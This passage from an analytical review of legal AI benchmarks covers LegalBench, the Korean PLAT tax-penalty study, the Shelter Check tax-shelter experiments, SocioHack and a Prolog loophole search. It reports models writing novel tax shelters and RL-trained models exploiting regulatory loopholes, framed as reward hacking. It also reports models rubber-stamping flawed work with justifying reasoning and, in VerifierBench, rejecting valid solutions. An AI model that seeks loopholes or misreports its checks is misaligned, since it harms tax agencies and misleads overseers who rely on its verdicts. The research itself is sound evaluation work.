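The exercise is still much easier than a real dispute, because almost every sentence corresponds to a factor in one of the legal tests. The answer key is also debatable. In another item, a prison company sells assets because its owners fear a lawsuit will bankrupt it. The expected answer includes the mere continuation exception, although the facts mention no shared owners, directors or staff. The exceptions overlap, and courts might apply different ones to the same facts, so a model could lose marks for a defensible answer.

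None of the four examples in the *LegalBench* paper is an ordinary asset sale that leaves the buyer free of the seller's debts. If the full task has no such cases either, it cannot test whether a model mistakes ordinary sales for mergers. The paper's results cover 20 models available by August 2023, so they are a weak guide to current systems.

In another task, the model has to say whether each of 60 loan contract clauses is a "J.Crew blocker". Lenders introduced these clauses after the retailer J.Crew used a loophole in its existing loan terms in 2016. It moved valuable intellectual property into a subsidiary that the terms did not restrict, and the subsidiary used the property as security for new borrowing. Applying a blocker would test substance over form better than identifying one. For example, one sample clause allows certain transfers if they have "a bona fide business purpose", so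 a judge would have to decide whether a stated purpose was genuine.

In the task based on Tax Court of Canada decisions, the model reads the text of a decision and identifies the outcome. A high score therefore shows that the model can understand a finished judgment, but not that it could have decided the case.

### Korean disputes over tax penalties

PLAT requires more judgment. A Korean taxpayer who fails to file or pay properly can owe a penalty on top of the original tax, unless they had a "justifiable reason." The statute does not define that phrase, so the courts have worked out its meaning case by case.

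Choi and colleagues chose 100 court decisions from 2007 to 2023. The taxpayer had a justifiable reason in half of them. OpenAI's o3 extracted the facts and each side's arguments, and a tax professional spent 30 to 40 minutes checking each case. The researchers then turned each case into three questions, for a total of 300. One is whether the penalty was lawful, with "don't know" allowed as an answer. Another is multiple choice, with four answers that include reasons, and the last requires an essay.

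The phrase "justifiable reason", like an anti-abuse standard, is too vague to apply by deduction. But it concerns excuses for breaking a rule, so the model rarely has to examine the substance of a transaction that complies with one.

In one sample case, the owner of a charging station had opened five bank accounts for the business without reporting them as business accounts. The owner argued that a penalty for the missing report put form above substance, because the tax return had disclosed the balances. The court upheld the penalty. A model that had learned to favour whichever side appeals to substance would get this case wrong.

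The best models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.79 on the lawful-or-unlawful questions. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision here is the share of the model's answers that are correct. Recall falls when the model says "don't know", unlike the recall of a detector. OpenAI's o3 always gave an answer, so its recall was 1.00, but its precision was only 0.65. Tossing a coin for every case would give a precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.67, so o3's F1 of 0.79 is a modest improvement on chance. When the researchers removed the "don't know" option, o3 was right 62% of the time.

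The researchers also divided the cases by topic into 36 easy and 64 hard ones. Judging by the topic descriptions, the court appears to have upheld the penalty in 32 of the easy cases, mostly because the taxpayer had misunderstood the law or overlooked an obvious fact. As the full set is evenly split, the court would have upheld it in only 18 of the hard cases. A model that approved every penalty would be right in 89% of the easy cases and 28% of the hard ones. The smaller o3-mini came close to those figures, with precision of 85% and 31%, so it may have been applying the principle that ignorance is no excuse in almost every case. The larger o3 was more balanced, at 71% and 62%.

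In their review of the models' errors, Choi and colleagues report that the models tended to stick to the rules where judges had considered a taxpayer's circumstances, such as whether it was feasible to comply. Models in simulated judging show a similar formalism.

The researchers then gave the models more help. In one set-up, the model received the results of a single search of statutes and precedents. In another, it searched at least three times and reasoned between searches. The most elaborate set-up added a simulated court, in which one copy of the model argued for the taxpayer, another argued for the tax authority and a third acted as judge.

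| Set-up | GPT-4.1: F1 | GPT-4.1: precision | o3: F1 | o3: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Single search | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Repeated searches | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Repeated searches and simulated court | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Repeated searching raised GPT-4.1's F1 by 0.11, but only because the model said "don't know" less often, not because its answers were more accurate. With 100 cases, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, but nothing in the table suggests that access to the law was the main obstacle. The models seem to have had more trouble weighing the facts under a vague standard.

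Accuracy rose sharply when the answer options included reasons. GPT-4.1 went from 55% on the two-option questions to 83% on the four-option ones, and o3 went from 62% to 77%, even though guessing among four options would have scored only 25%. The researchers suggest that reasoning backwards from a proposed conclusion may be easier for models.

A simpler explanation is that some of the options made the answer obvious. One option in a sample question rejects a penalty because the company's business was building and selling ships, which is irrelevant to the dispute. The researchers checked that the correct options did not stand out by length or by sharing words with the question, but those checks would not detect a legally absurd option. Showing a model the options without the case would be a better test.

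All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so PLAT is a better guide to what makes such cases hard than to how well current systems handle them.

### Cases a model may already know

Models can also memorise benchmarks that are freely available online, as they appeared to do with US Supreme Court cases in Zheng and colleagues' study. *LegalBench* has been public since 2023, and newer models may have trained on its questions. Memorisation probably affected the PLAT results less, since a model that had memorised the Korean decisions should have scored higher than 65%.

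Nay and colleagues avoided the problem by generating new questions, but their method works only if a program can calculate the correct answer. Nobody can write a short program that determines whether a transaction has economic substance. A test of that judgment therefore needs new cases written by lawyers, or decisions issued after the model finished training. *Liberty Global* could have been used to test only models trained before April 2026.

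Another precaution is to change the facts of a known case so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, as some robustness tests do.

### Facts written after the decision

Even an obscure judgment is a poor substitute for a case file, because the judge has already picked out the facts that matter. A tax inspector examining Gregory's affairs in 1928 would have seen a certificate of incorporation, a share transfer and a tax return, and would have had to work out that Averill's inactivity was important, which the Supreme Court points out in its opinion.

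A tax professional reviewed PLAT's cases for any unintended disclosure of the decision. This review can remove sentences that reveal the result, but the remaining facts are still those the judge selected.

Leaving out a judge's findings can cause the opposite problem. In another PLAT case, a shipbuilder had permission to pay its corporate tax late and assumed that this also covered a related local tax. It said a tax official had confirmed this, but the tax authority denied it. The question includes both claims but no evidence about which is true. If the court's decision depended on whether an official had confirmed it, a model could reason well and still get the answer wrong. Some errors on PLAT may therefore reflect missing evidence.

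An experimenter could measure the effect by giving models the same dispute in three forms: the judge's statement of facts, the two sides' written arguments, and the original documents. If models were much less accurate with the original documents than with the judge's statement, much of their apparent skill would have come from how the judge stated the facts. The original documents are often confidential in tax cases, which probably helps explain why benchmarks rely on published judgments.

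### Predicting the outcome and giving the reason

Predicting case outcomes is a popular benchmark task because court records supply large numbers of correct answers. The benchmarks compared in *PLawBench* (2026) include collections of 85,000 cases from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and 11,500 from the European Court of Human Rights. Many of these benchmarks count a correct prediction regardless of the reasoning behind it.

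In anti-abuse cases, a model can easily predict the right result for the wrong reason. If it predicts that Gregory will lose because she wanted to save tax, the outcome is correct, but the same reasoning would give the wrong answer in *Cottage Savings*, where the taxpayer also wanted to save tax but won.

Some benchmarks grade the model's reasoning. For certain tasks, *LegalBench* has a model explain its answer and scores whether the explanation is free of errors and whether it contains analysis. An explanation that restates the rule and the facts and then states the correct result is scored as error-free but lacking analysis.

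*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) divides Korean judgments into trees of connected issues and grades a model on the issues as well as the final order, so a grader can find the step where the model went wrong. One worked example concerns a fraudulent conveyance, a transfer that puts a debtor's property out of creditors' reach. A tree for *Gregory* might list as separate issues whether the transfer met the statutory definition, whether Averill had any business function, and whether a "reorganization" requires one. A model that predicted the result by relying on motive would still get the last issue wrong.

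The essays in PLAT show that a plausible answer can be far from sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, meeting about 71% of the grading criteria by an automated grader's count. That figure excludes the four criteria on whether an essay stated and cited the law correctly, because the grader could not check them. When human experts marked a sample of o3's essays, they gave no credit on those criteria 91% of the time.

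## Tax shelters as a test of verification and invention

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether language models could check known American tax strategies, fill in a missing step and write whole strategies from scratch. It started with tax shelters, whereas most legal benchmarks start with a dispute that a judge has already summarised. Its dataset, Shelter Check, shares its name with an earlier paper, *Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022), which proposed using AI to find such strategies so that Congress or the Treasury could shut them down.

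The experiment is the nearest thing to a direct test of models on tax avoidance. It gives useful evidence on whether they can tell if a scheme satisfies the text of the law, but much less on whether they can tell when satisfying the text is not enough.

### How the dataset describes a shelter

The dataset breaks each of 36 strategies into six main parts. The table shows these parts for strategy 1, in which an American taxpayer claims a loss on property that lost its value while a foreigner owned it. "Basis" is the figure, usually the original cost, from which tax law measures a gain or loss.

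| Part | Strategy 1 |
|---|---|
| Authorities | Excerpts from the tax law on which the strategy relies |
| Background | A foreign person owns an asset with a basis of $100 and a value of $20 |
| Goals | The American recognises an $80 loss, and the foreign person keeps property rights worth as much as the asset |
| Steps | Five steps, in which the foreign person puts the asset into a trust and the American later gets the sole power to take the property or income of a subtrust |
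| Analysis | Numbered legal reasoning, which begins with the trust taking over the $100 basis |
| Sabotaged step | The foreign person gets the power instead of the American |

The power matters because tax law generally treats a person who can take a trust's property as its owner. If the foreign person holds the power, the American cannot claim the loss.

Twenty-nine of the strategies come from the public register of listed transactions, arrangements that the IRS has identified as tax avoidance and that taxpayers must report. Four come from court decisions, two from well-known drafting flaws in the 2017 tax law, and one from an IRS news release. These sources leave out the working details, so tax lawyers had to reconstruct the steps, which took at least nine hours for each strategy and 40 hours for one.

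The 36 strategies have 153 steps in total, and the legal analysis has 193. In 21 of the strategies, the taxpayer avoids tax entirely through clever use of the legal text. Ten others delay the tax, and five shift income between taxpayers.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues left out shelters that depend on uncertain valuations. This makes sense in a test of legal reading, but it excludes cases in which a judge must find out what something was really worth. The files also state the taxpayer's goals, which always include reducing tax. A model therefore never has to discover a motive or a hidden fact, as an auditor did in *Patel*.

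### The viable and correct standards

The researchers asked each verification question in two ways. In one version, they asked whether an analysis or result was "potentially viable", even if not necessarily correct. In the other, they asked whether it was correct, based on the information and authorities in the prompt.

Viability corresponds to the "reasonable basis" standard in American tax law. A taxpayer who discloses a strategy can avoid penalties if one or more legal authorities give it a reasonable basis, even if the strategy later fails. Correctness is stricter and requires the authorities to fully support the strategy. According to Blair-Stanek and colleagues, many strategies are viable but would fail in court, and the taxpayers who use them hope to escape an audit.

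The study's viable standard matches penalty law least closely for schemes without economic substance. Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) reports that the Tax Court in *Patel* upheld a 40% strict-liability penalty, so the taxpayer's good faith was no defence. Disclosure can reduce that penalty only if the taxpayer makes it when filing the return. A scheme could therefore meet the viable standard and still lead to a penalty.

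### Verification with and without expert analysis

Three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did most of the checking. Llama 3.3 70B, which does not produce intermediate reasoning in the same way, served as a baseline. Each model received the authorities, background and steps, and for some questions also the experts' analysis. A strategy counted as verified only if the model's answer was yes for every goal.

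| What the model accepted | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis steps, as viable (of 193) | 193 | 193 | 185 |
| Analysis steps, as correct (of 193) | 166 | 170 | 157 |
| Strategies with analysis, as viable (of 36) | 36 | 36 | 34 |
| Strategies with analysis, as correct (of 36) | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Strategies without analysis, as viable (of 36) | 35 | 35 | 34 |
| Strategies without analysis, as correct (of 36) | 26 | 22 | 31 |
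| Sabotaged strategies, as viable (of 36) | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Sabotaged strategies, as correct (of 36) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect scores in the top row are largely due to editing, because the experts had shown their analysis to the same three models and revised it to meet every legally valid objection. The revisions resolved all the concerns that o3 and Claude raised. Gemini's remaining objections were mistaken. One did not account for the fact that an American company receives dividends from its wholly owned American subsidiary tax-free.

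The editing shows that people can redraft a legal argument until a particular model accepts every step. The experts were fixing real gaps, but a shelter's promoter could use the same process to find wording that a tax agency's model would accept.

All three models accepted fewer analysis steps and strategies as correct than as viable. This is modest evidence that they can apply a legal threshold when a prompt describes it, though any reader who understood the words "even if it is not necessarily correct" would probably also accept more as viable.

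When given the experts' analysis, Claude rated 33 strategies correct instead of 22, and o3 rated 29 correct instead of 26. Gemini's count fell from 31 to 27, apparently because the detailed reasoning gave it more to object to.

Claude's increase may mean that it needed help to see how the authorities fit together, or that a one-sided argument swayed it, as happened to several models in Suttle and Lillis's experiments with advocates. The analysis explains only why a strategy arguably works, so a fair comparison would add an equally polished analysis of why it fails.

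### Sabotaged strategies and agreement bias

The sabotaged strategies should have been easy to reject. A domain expert would have called none of the 36 viable, but o3 accepted 12, Gemini 14 and Claude 20. Llama was much more likely to accept them than the other three models.

The zeros for "correct" result from how the experts wrote the test, so they are not findings about the models. When the experts first drafted the sabotaged steps, the models kept calling some of the broken strategies correct because they made factual assumptions that nothing in the file supported and that allowed the strategy to succeed. The experts rewrote the steps to rule out those assumptions, and continued until all three reasoning models called none of the 36 correct.

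The experts did not monitor the viable answers during this process. Clearer sabotage probably reduced those counts too, so the models might have accepted even more of the first drafts. The unsupported assumptions are also worrying in themselves, because audit files usually have gaps, and a model that fills them with whatever makes the scheme work favors the taxpayer without evidence.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues attribute the results to agreement bias. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) had studied the same tendency outside law by asking models that process both text and images to judge whether software agents and robots had completed their tasks. The models approved too much flawed work, sometimes detecting only half of the failures, and wrote reasoning that justified the mistaken approvals. The bias was worse when the only possible answers were success and failure,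 and the tax questions also called for a yes or no.

Andrade and colleagues tested a remedy in which the model first describes what good performance would look like, before it sees what the agent did, and then judges the agent's work against that description. This raised failure detection by up to 25 percentage points. In a tax case, the model could first read only the authorities and goals and list what any successful strategy would have to achieve. For strategy 1, the list might include that the American must count as the owner of the asset. It would then be harder to overlook that the sabotaged version gives the power to someone else.

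Models can also be too strict when they check work. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to check whether AI agents had completed their tasks. The programs accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid solutions, depending on the model, but rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. Writing a checking program differs from answering a legal question, because a program that accepts only one exact result will reject valid alternatives. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the task, so nobody should assume that a tax model will be too lenient or too strict without testing it.

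The tax study also does not show how much of the error comes from agreement bias. In both of its questions, "yes" favoured the strategy, and the wording "potentially viable" encourages that answer. Asking instead whether the strategy definitely fails would help separate agreement bias from a generous reading of "viable", because a model that tends to agree would still answer "yes", while one that only reads the term generously would answer "no".

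Whatever the cause, these errors concern the form of the strategies. The sabotage in strategy 1 gives a legal power to the wrong person, which a strict formalist would notice by reading the trust provisions carefully. An investigator needs that skill, because rejecting a scheme that fails on the text requires no anti-abuse doctrine. But a model could reject all 36 sabotaged strategies and still fail to identify the originals as abusive.

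### Filling in a missing step

Next, the researchers removed one step at a time and asked the models to replace it with one that would meet the goals. An investigator who has found four transactions in what looks like a five-part scheme might use this ability to work out the fifth. The test covered 144 steps from 34 strategies, and the other two strategies served as worked examples.

The answers received grades from 0 (nothing in common with the original step) to 3 (the same as the original step). Gemini did best overall, and Llama was well behind the others. All three reasoning models improved when the prompt included one worked example and got worse again with two. At best, slightly more than half of the answers earned a 3.

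The grades measure resemblance to the original, so they probably understate what the models could do. A fundamentally different step would have earned at most a 1, even if it also made the strategy work. Resemblance is the right measure for an investigator trying to reconstruct what a taxpayer did, but someone designing a shelter can use any step that works.

OpenAI's o3 graded all the answers, including its own. The researchers had tested automatic grading on a separate set of answers, using the older o1. Spearman's ρ between o1's grades and a human expert's, which measures how similarly the two ranked the answers, was 0.89.

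Blair-Stanek and colleagues infer from the mediocre scores that the models had not memorised the strategies to any great extent, although the public sources were almost certainly in their training data. That seems right for the detailed steps, which those sources omit. The models may still have remembered that the IRS objected to a particular kind of scheme, but if so, they called most of the schemes correct anyway.

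### Strategies written from scratch

The generation test used two older models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model received the authorities, background and goals of all 36 known strategies, but not the steps, and wrote a strategy for each one. A tax expert then researched and graded the 72 results.

A strategy scored 3 if it worked legally under the authorities given, met the goals and took account of basic economic and commercial reality. It did not have to match the known strategy. A strategy that needed only a minor change, or that ignored some legal or economic issue, scored 2. One that needed major changes scored 1, and one that could not be fixed scored 0.

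| | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies with full marks | 11 of 36 | 7 of 36 |
| Average grade | 1.47 | 1.23 |

Most of o1-preview's strategies earned either a 0 or a 3, while Claude's grades were spread more evenly. The models had a great deal of help in producing the 7 strategies out of 36 that worked. The prompt contained the relevant passages of the provisions that a known shelter had exploited, and told the model to use them. Even 7 would be impressive if the models had started with the whole of American tax law. Somebody looking for new shelters would first have to find a promising combination of provisions in hundreds of thousands of pages of legal material.

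One of the o1-preview strategies that received full marks appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund (a type of pooled investment) and a straddle (a pair of investments in which one side gains what the other loses). The fund realises the loss while the taxpayer has a large share of it, and realises the gain after other investors' shares have grown, so the taxpayer gets most of the loss and little of the gain. Because both sides close in the same tax year, the strategy avoids the restrictions Congress placed on straddles.

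The researchers searched court decisions, IRS documents and other material for the same idea and did not find it. They concede that o1-preview's training data could have included private tax-planning documents, but think it unlikely because advisers guard those closely. The prompt was based on a known shelter that also used common trust funds and straddles, so o1-preview found a new way to use components that someone had already combined in a shelter.

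### Sorting the strategies that work from those that don't

A tax agency that generated strategies in bulk would need a way to choose which ones its experts should examine. The sabotage test gives a rough idea of how much a model could help. Suppose 30 of 100 generated strategies worked, which is close to o1-preview's rate. If the rates from the sabotage test carried over, o3 would judge about 29 of the 30 working strategies viable, along with 23 of the 70 failures, so the experts would have about half as many to read. Claude Sonnet 4 would judge 29 working strategies and 39 failures viable.

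A more direct test was less encouraging. The researchers gave the four verification models the expert's grading rubric and had them grade a sample of the strategies that o1-preview and Claude 3.5 had written. Spearman's ρ between the models' grades and the expert's was 0.48 for both o3 and Gemini, and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 never gave a 0 and graded half of the strategies higher than the expert had, and Llama was even more generous.

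These correlations are far below the 0.89 for missing steps, and the researchers suggest that a whole strategy is harder to grade than a single step. Another difference is that the model graded missing steps by comparing each answer with the original, but had to work out the law itself to grade a new strategy. The human grade is also an imperfect standard, since such strategies involve debatable legal judgments. A second expert's grades would have shown how closely two specialists agree, and therefore how high a model could reasonably score.

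### Testing the results for substance over form

Although the new straddle strategy had earned full marks in their study, the same three researchers later called it "probably a loser in court" and thought taxpayers would likely have to report it to the IRS. TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) excerpts their later article.

Both judgments can be right, because the rubric covered whether a strategy worked on the authorities given, while a court could consider much more, including whether the taxpayer's economic position had changed meaningfully apart from tax when the two sides of the straddle cancelled out. The rubric's reference to economic and commercial reality evidently did not include that question. The 11 and 7 full marks therefore count strategies that satisfy the text, and an unknown number of them would fail under an anti-abuse standard.

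The same problem affects the verification results. Without the experts' analysis, the models called between 22 and 31 of the 36 known strategies correct. This looks like widespread formalism, since the IRS had listed 29 of the strategies as tax avoidance and many such schemes would fail in court. In strategy 1, for example, the American claims an $80 loss that someone else suffered.

But the researchers asked the models whether the goals were met under authorities that the experts had selected and trimmed to the parts the strategy needed, not what a court would do. They did not ask the models to consider the economic substance or step-transaction doctrines. A careful lawyer given the same instructions might also answer yes and add a warning, which a yes-or-no format does not allow.

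The stricter question also has no answer key. The IRS list gives the agency's view, and the agency can list a transaction without a court having agreed. Federal Tax Procedure (2024) describes a 2022 case in which the Tax Court set aside an IRS notice listing a transaction. The case concerned whether the agency had followed the required procedure, so it did not settle whether the scheme worked. The two strategies based on drafting flaws in the 2017 law are also uncertain, because a court might decide that only Congress could fix them. Some of the models' "correct" answers may therefore be right even under a substance-over-form approach.

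There is good evidence that models can miss a problem simply because the prompt gives them a different task. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted contradictions into short tax cases from the SARA benchmark. In one case, Alice and Bob file both jointly and separately in the same year. The researchers told each model to calculate the tax, or to give no answer if the facts did not determine one. The four most accurate models declined to answer in at most 15% of the contradictory cases, and usually returned the same figure as they would have without the contradiction. When asked in a separate prompt whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, the same models identified 75% to 83% of the contradictions.

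A contradiction between two sentences is much easier to see than a lack of economic substance, so the percentages do not apply to tax shelters. The warning against assuming that a model is unaware of a problem because it didn't mention it still applies. A model that called strategy 1 correct may have been able to explain why a court would reject it.

Researchers could largely settle the matter by adding a prompt with the same file and this question: "Would a court uphold the claimed tax result after applying the economic substance doctrine, the step-transaction doctrine and any other anti-abuse rule?" If o3's acceptances fell sharply from 26, its earlier answers would mostly reflect the narrower question. If they barely changed, and independent tax lawyers expected most of the schemes to fail, that would be strong evidence that o3 could not apply the doctrines to realistic schemes.

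The test would also need lawful arrangements in the same format, such as those in *Cottage Savings* and *Summa Holdings*, with their tax goals stated just as openly. Without them, a model that rejected everything with a tax motive would get a high score. Such over-rejection is a danger when prompts invite criticism. When Sadowski and Chudziak asked models to check unaltered cases, 80% of the time the models said a required fact was missing.

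Another version of the question could omit the doctrine and ask only whether a court would uphold the result. Comparing answers to this version with answers to the one that names the doctrine would show whether a model identifies the issue unprompted. An inspector who already suspects that a transaction lacks economic substance can ask the model about it, but an agency screening thousands of returns needs a model that can detect the problem without being asked.

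### Results from older models

The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published Blair-Stanek and colleagues' paper in March 2026, but the three reasoning models that checked strategies date from 2025, and the two that wrote strategies from scratch date from 2024. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on current models. Reasoning models did better than Llama on every task, so current systems would probably score higher, but how much higher is unknown.

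Outsiders cannot easily run the full test because the researchers have publicly released only five of the 36 strategies. They withheld the rest to keep them out of training data and away from people who want to design shelters. They have given the complete set to researchers at the IRS and offer it to others who want to help fight tax avoidance and sign an agreement.

Newer work addresses parts of the same problem. One of the hardest tasks in *TaxPraBen*, the Chinese tax benchmark, is to propose tax plans for a business and calculate the savings from each. Outside tax, *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) discusses researchers who used language models to find what they believe are previously unrecorded vulnerabilities in German law. If models have improved faster at inventing schemes than at judging them, the scarce resource will be experts' time to check the results.

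## Systems that search laws and regulations for loopholes

Shelter Check chose the relevant provisions before asking a model for a scheme. Other researchers have automated more of the search by having a program propose many plans under a set of rules and learn which ones work. Some train a language model in a simulation of a regulation, while others translate the law into computer code and explore what the code permits.

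### Rediscovering loopholes that amendments closed

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compares regulations to the scoring rules used in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Models sometimes learn to score well without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. Regulations also attach rewards to measurable outcomes and state only part of what their makers wanted, so the same training might teach a model to exploit them.

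The SocioHack benchmark contains 72 simulated settings. For 32 of them, the researchers took a real regulation with a documented loophole, removed the amendments that later closed it, and kept those amendments as the answer key. The subjects include executives' share-trading plans, corporate bankruptcy, drug patents, international profit shifting and the salary cap in American basketball. *Import AI 460* (Clark, 2026) lists others, such as securing seabed mining rights and selling as much alcohol as food-service rules allow. Another 20 settings contain loopholes that a language model planted and human annotators checked. The last 20 move the planted loopholes to invented worlds, where a hospital might be called a "restoration sanctum".

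In the airline setting, the model plays a traveller who earns a point for every dollar saved on a fare and 50 points for arriving, and who loses points for penalties. The prompt doesn't mention loopholes. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the regulation, the scoring rules and any patches so far, and writes six plans.
2. A simulator, run by Gemini 3 Flash, matches each plan to a fixed list of actions, works out their effects and adds up the points. The model in training never sees the list or the rules for working out effects.
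3. Each plan earns a reward, and the training moves the model towards the better plans.
4. The system turns each successful exploit into a patch, a new rule forbidding it, and adds the patch to the next prompt.

A plan that breaks a patch or is malformed earns nothing. Any other plan earns

R = η + q

where η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it does not, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how the plan ranks within its group. The model therefore gains most from a plan that satisfies every current rule and still sets a new record. Ten rounds produce 60 plans for each setting.

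Gemini 3 Flash also judged whether a plan exploited the weakness that an amendment had fixed. Recall is the share of amendments that at least one plan matched, and precision is the share of plans that matched an amendment. Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three methods that had the same number of attempts but left the model unchanged.

| | Recall, historical | Precision, historical | Recall, planted | Recall, invented worlds |
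|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 91% | 52% | 52% |
| Unchanged model, one batch of plans | 54% | 84% | 44% | 61% |
| Unchanged model, shown new patches each round | 43% | 79% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search, combining and altering plans | 53% | 79% | 52% | 59% |

Training made less difference than the study's title suggests. The unchanged model recovered 54% of the historical amendments just by writing 60 plans for a high score, and it did better than the trained model in the invented worlds. Clark finds the high scores unsurprising and describes the tasks as tests of capability with "some dash of grey morality". That seems right, but a request for a high score is still enough to produce loopholes. Four other open models, some much smaller, recovered 46% to 52% of the amendments after the same training. The researchers did not test any closed frontier model.

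Memory probably explains part of the historical result, because the loopholes are public and some are famous. In the drug-patent setting, the trained model's findings roughly followed the order of the real reforms, from a 2003 statute to a 2013 Supreme Court decision and then to bills that Congress has not passed. A model that had read about drug-patent reform could produce that sequence without reasoning from the rules. Memory is a poorer explanation for the results in the invented worlds, where every method recovered at least half of the planted fixes. Training on the historical settings also carried over. The best version of the model trained only on those settings beat models trained directly on the planted and invented ones by more than 15 points, though picking the best version after the fact inflates the margin.

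### What counts as a match

One of the trained model's airline plans matched nine of the ten withheld amendments. It recommends "hidden city" ticketing, which means buying a cheap ticket that connects through the city you want and skipping the last flight. It also advises carrying only hand luggage, because checked bags would go on to the final destination, and not linking frequent flyer accounts to these bookings. But the same plan includes ordinary money-saving advice, such as booking seven to sixteen weeks ahead. A single broad paragraph can therefore earn credit for most of an answer key, so recall measures how many ideas a plan mentions more than whether it works them out in detail.

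Two people independently checked the judge's answers on 100 pairs of plans and amendments, half of which the judge had labeled as matches, and a third person settled their disagreements. The judge agreed with the final human answer on 93 pairs. The two people had agreed with each other on only 83, so deciding whether a plan uses a particular loophole is hard for people too.

In three of its seven errors, the judge counted a plan as exploiting a loophole when it did what the amendment required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes. In the other four, it missed a plan that depended on a condition the amendment removed without naming. One of these plans built a regional airline entirely from nineteen-seat aircraft, and the amendment closed a certification threshold at thirty seats. These mistakes suggest that the judge sometimes relied on shared wording instead of comparing how the plan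 and the amendment worked.

Every reward depended on how the simulator interpreted a plan. Human annotators accepted its interpretation in 90% of their 128 judgments. Both annotators accepted it for 34 of the 46 plans in which the simulator had recorded at least one action. When asked which of two plans the simulator would prefer, the policy model was right 54% of the time. This is some evidence that the plans target the rules rather than the simulator's quirks, although training can shape a model's plans in ways the model cannot predict when asked.

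Liu and colleagues describe plans that match no amendment as "novel". These made up 13% of distinct plans in the historical settings and about a third in the others. Plans of this kind also count as errors in the precision figure. Some may be new loopholes, and others may be harmless or unworkable. The researchers accept that such plans need a feasibility check, which a model's ratings cannot fully provide.

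### Defences against the search

When the researchers multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still recovered most of the historical ones. They also tried several standard ways of restraining training in three settings with ten amendments each, where the undefended model had recovered 70% of the amendments on average. Making the model's writing less random was the most effective, reducing the share recovered to 57%. That is a difference of only about four of the 30 amendments, so the comparison between defences is rough.

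Closing loopholes one at a time worked only partly. In five settings the researchers continued for 100 rounds, and the model kept finding new loopholes long after its scores had peaked. Later plans often kept the same mechanism and adopted the wording of the patches, many of which had targeted only the visible way of scoring points. Legislatures have the same trouble with specific anti-avoidance provisions. However, the pass rate in the last round was 0% in four settings and 17% in the fifth, so the accumulated patches may have blocked more than the researchers' emphasis on endless adaptation implies.

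None of these defences resembles the economic substance doctrine. A plan that obeys the listed rules can be penalised for its simulated consequences, but the system does not assess whether a court should disregard the plan. Replacing the accumulated patches with one general anti-abuse clause would test something closer to the legal problem, though someone would first have to decide how the simulator should apply the clause.

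### Searching a formal model of tax law

In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) calculated a plan's tax bill with a program that follows explicit legal rules, so the result does not depend on a language model's reading of the plan. They tested the program on the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a structure that multinational companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020. In outline, an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed intellectual property to a Dutch company, which licensed it to other companies in the group.

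The researchers wrote selected company and tax laws as rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic. The simulation starts with an American parent that owns a patent. At each step, if the relevant law allows, the simulation can create a subsidiary or license or transfer the patent. It then calculates the tax due in each country and subtracts the cost of setting up the structure. The search expands simple structures first, then gradually favours profitable ones, while keeping some ordinary structures for comparison.

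To find loopholes, Fratrič and colleagues compared only the plans that earned revenue in all four main countries. The simulation fixes the revenue from each country, for example at $700 million in the United States and $30 million in Ireland, so these plans are economically equivalent and should have nearly the same after-tax profits. When the researchers sorted the plans by profit, they found groups separated by sharp jumps. The most profitable group used each of two Dutch tax provisions about 2.9 times per plan, compared with at most 0.6 times in the other groups.

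This comparison resembles the first part of the test in section 7701(o). Holding the business constant and looking for a change in tax is a way to check whether the arrangement changed anything besides tax. But a jump in profit is only a warning sign, because a tax credit that Congress created to encourage investment would also cause a jump if some plans claimed it and others did not.

The researchers also had to account for the unnecessary steps that real taxpayers add to disguise their plans. They proved that if profit depends only on the final structure and each step costs the same, the most profitable plan is the one that reaches that structure in the fewest steps. An analyst can then ignore the extra steps, much as a court does under the step-transaction doctrine. The first assumption fails when timing affects the tax. In *Liberty Global*, the tax result depended on completing a sale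 before the end of the subsidiary's tax year, so an analyst who looked only at the final ownership would have missed the scheme.

Finally, a learning program used information about who owned, managed and licensed what to derive rules for recognising the high-profit plans. The paper appears to have swapped the labels on the program's two reported scores, which fit a recall of 67% and a false-positive rate of 0.6%. The rules recovered the outline of the Irish, Dutch and Bermudan structure. However, the researchers defined avoidance in this exercise as profit above a threshold, so the program had learned to recognise high profit.

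### Where the translation fails

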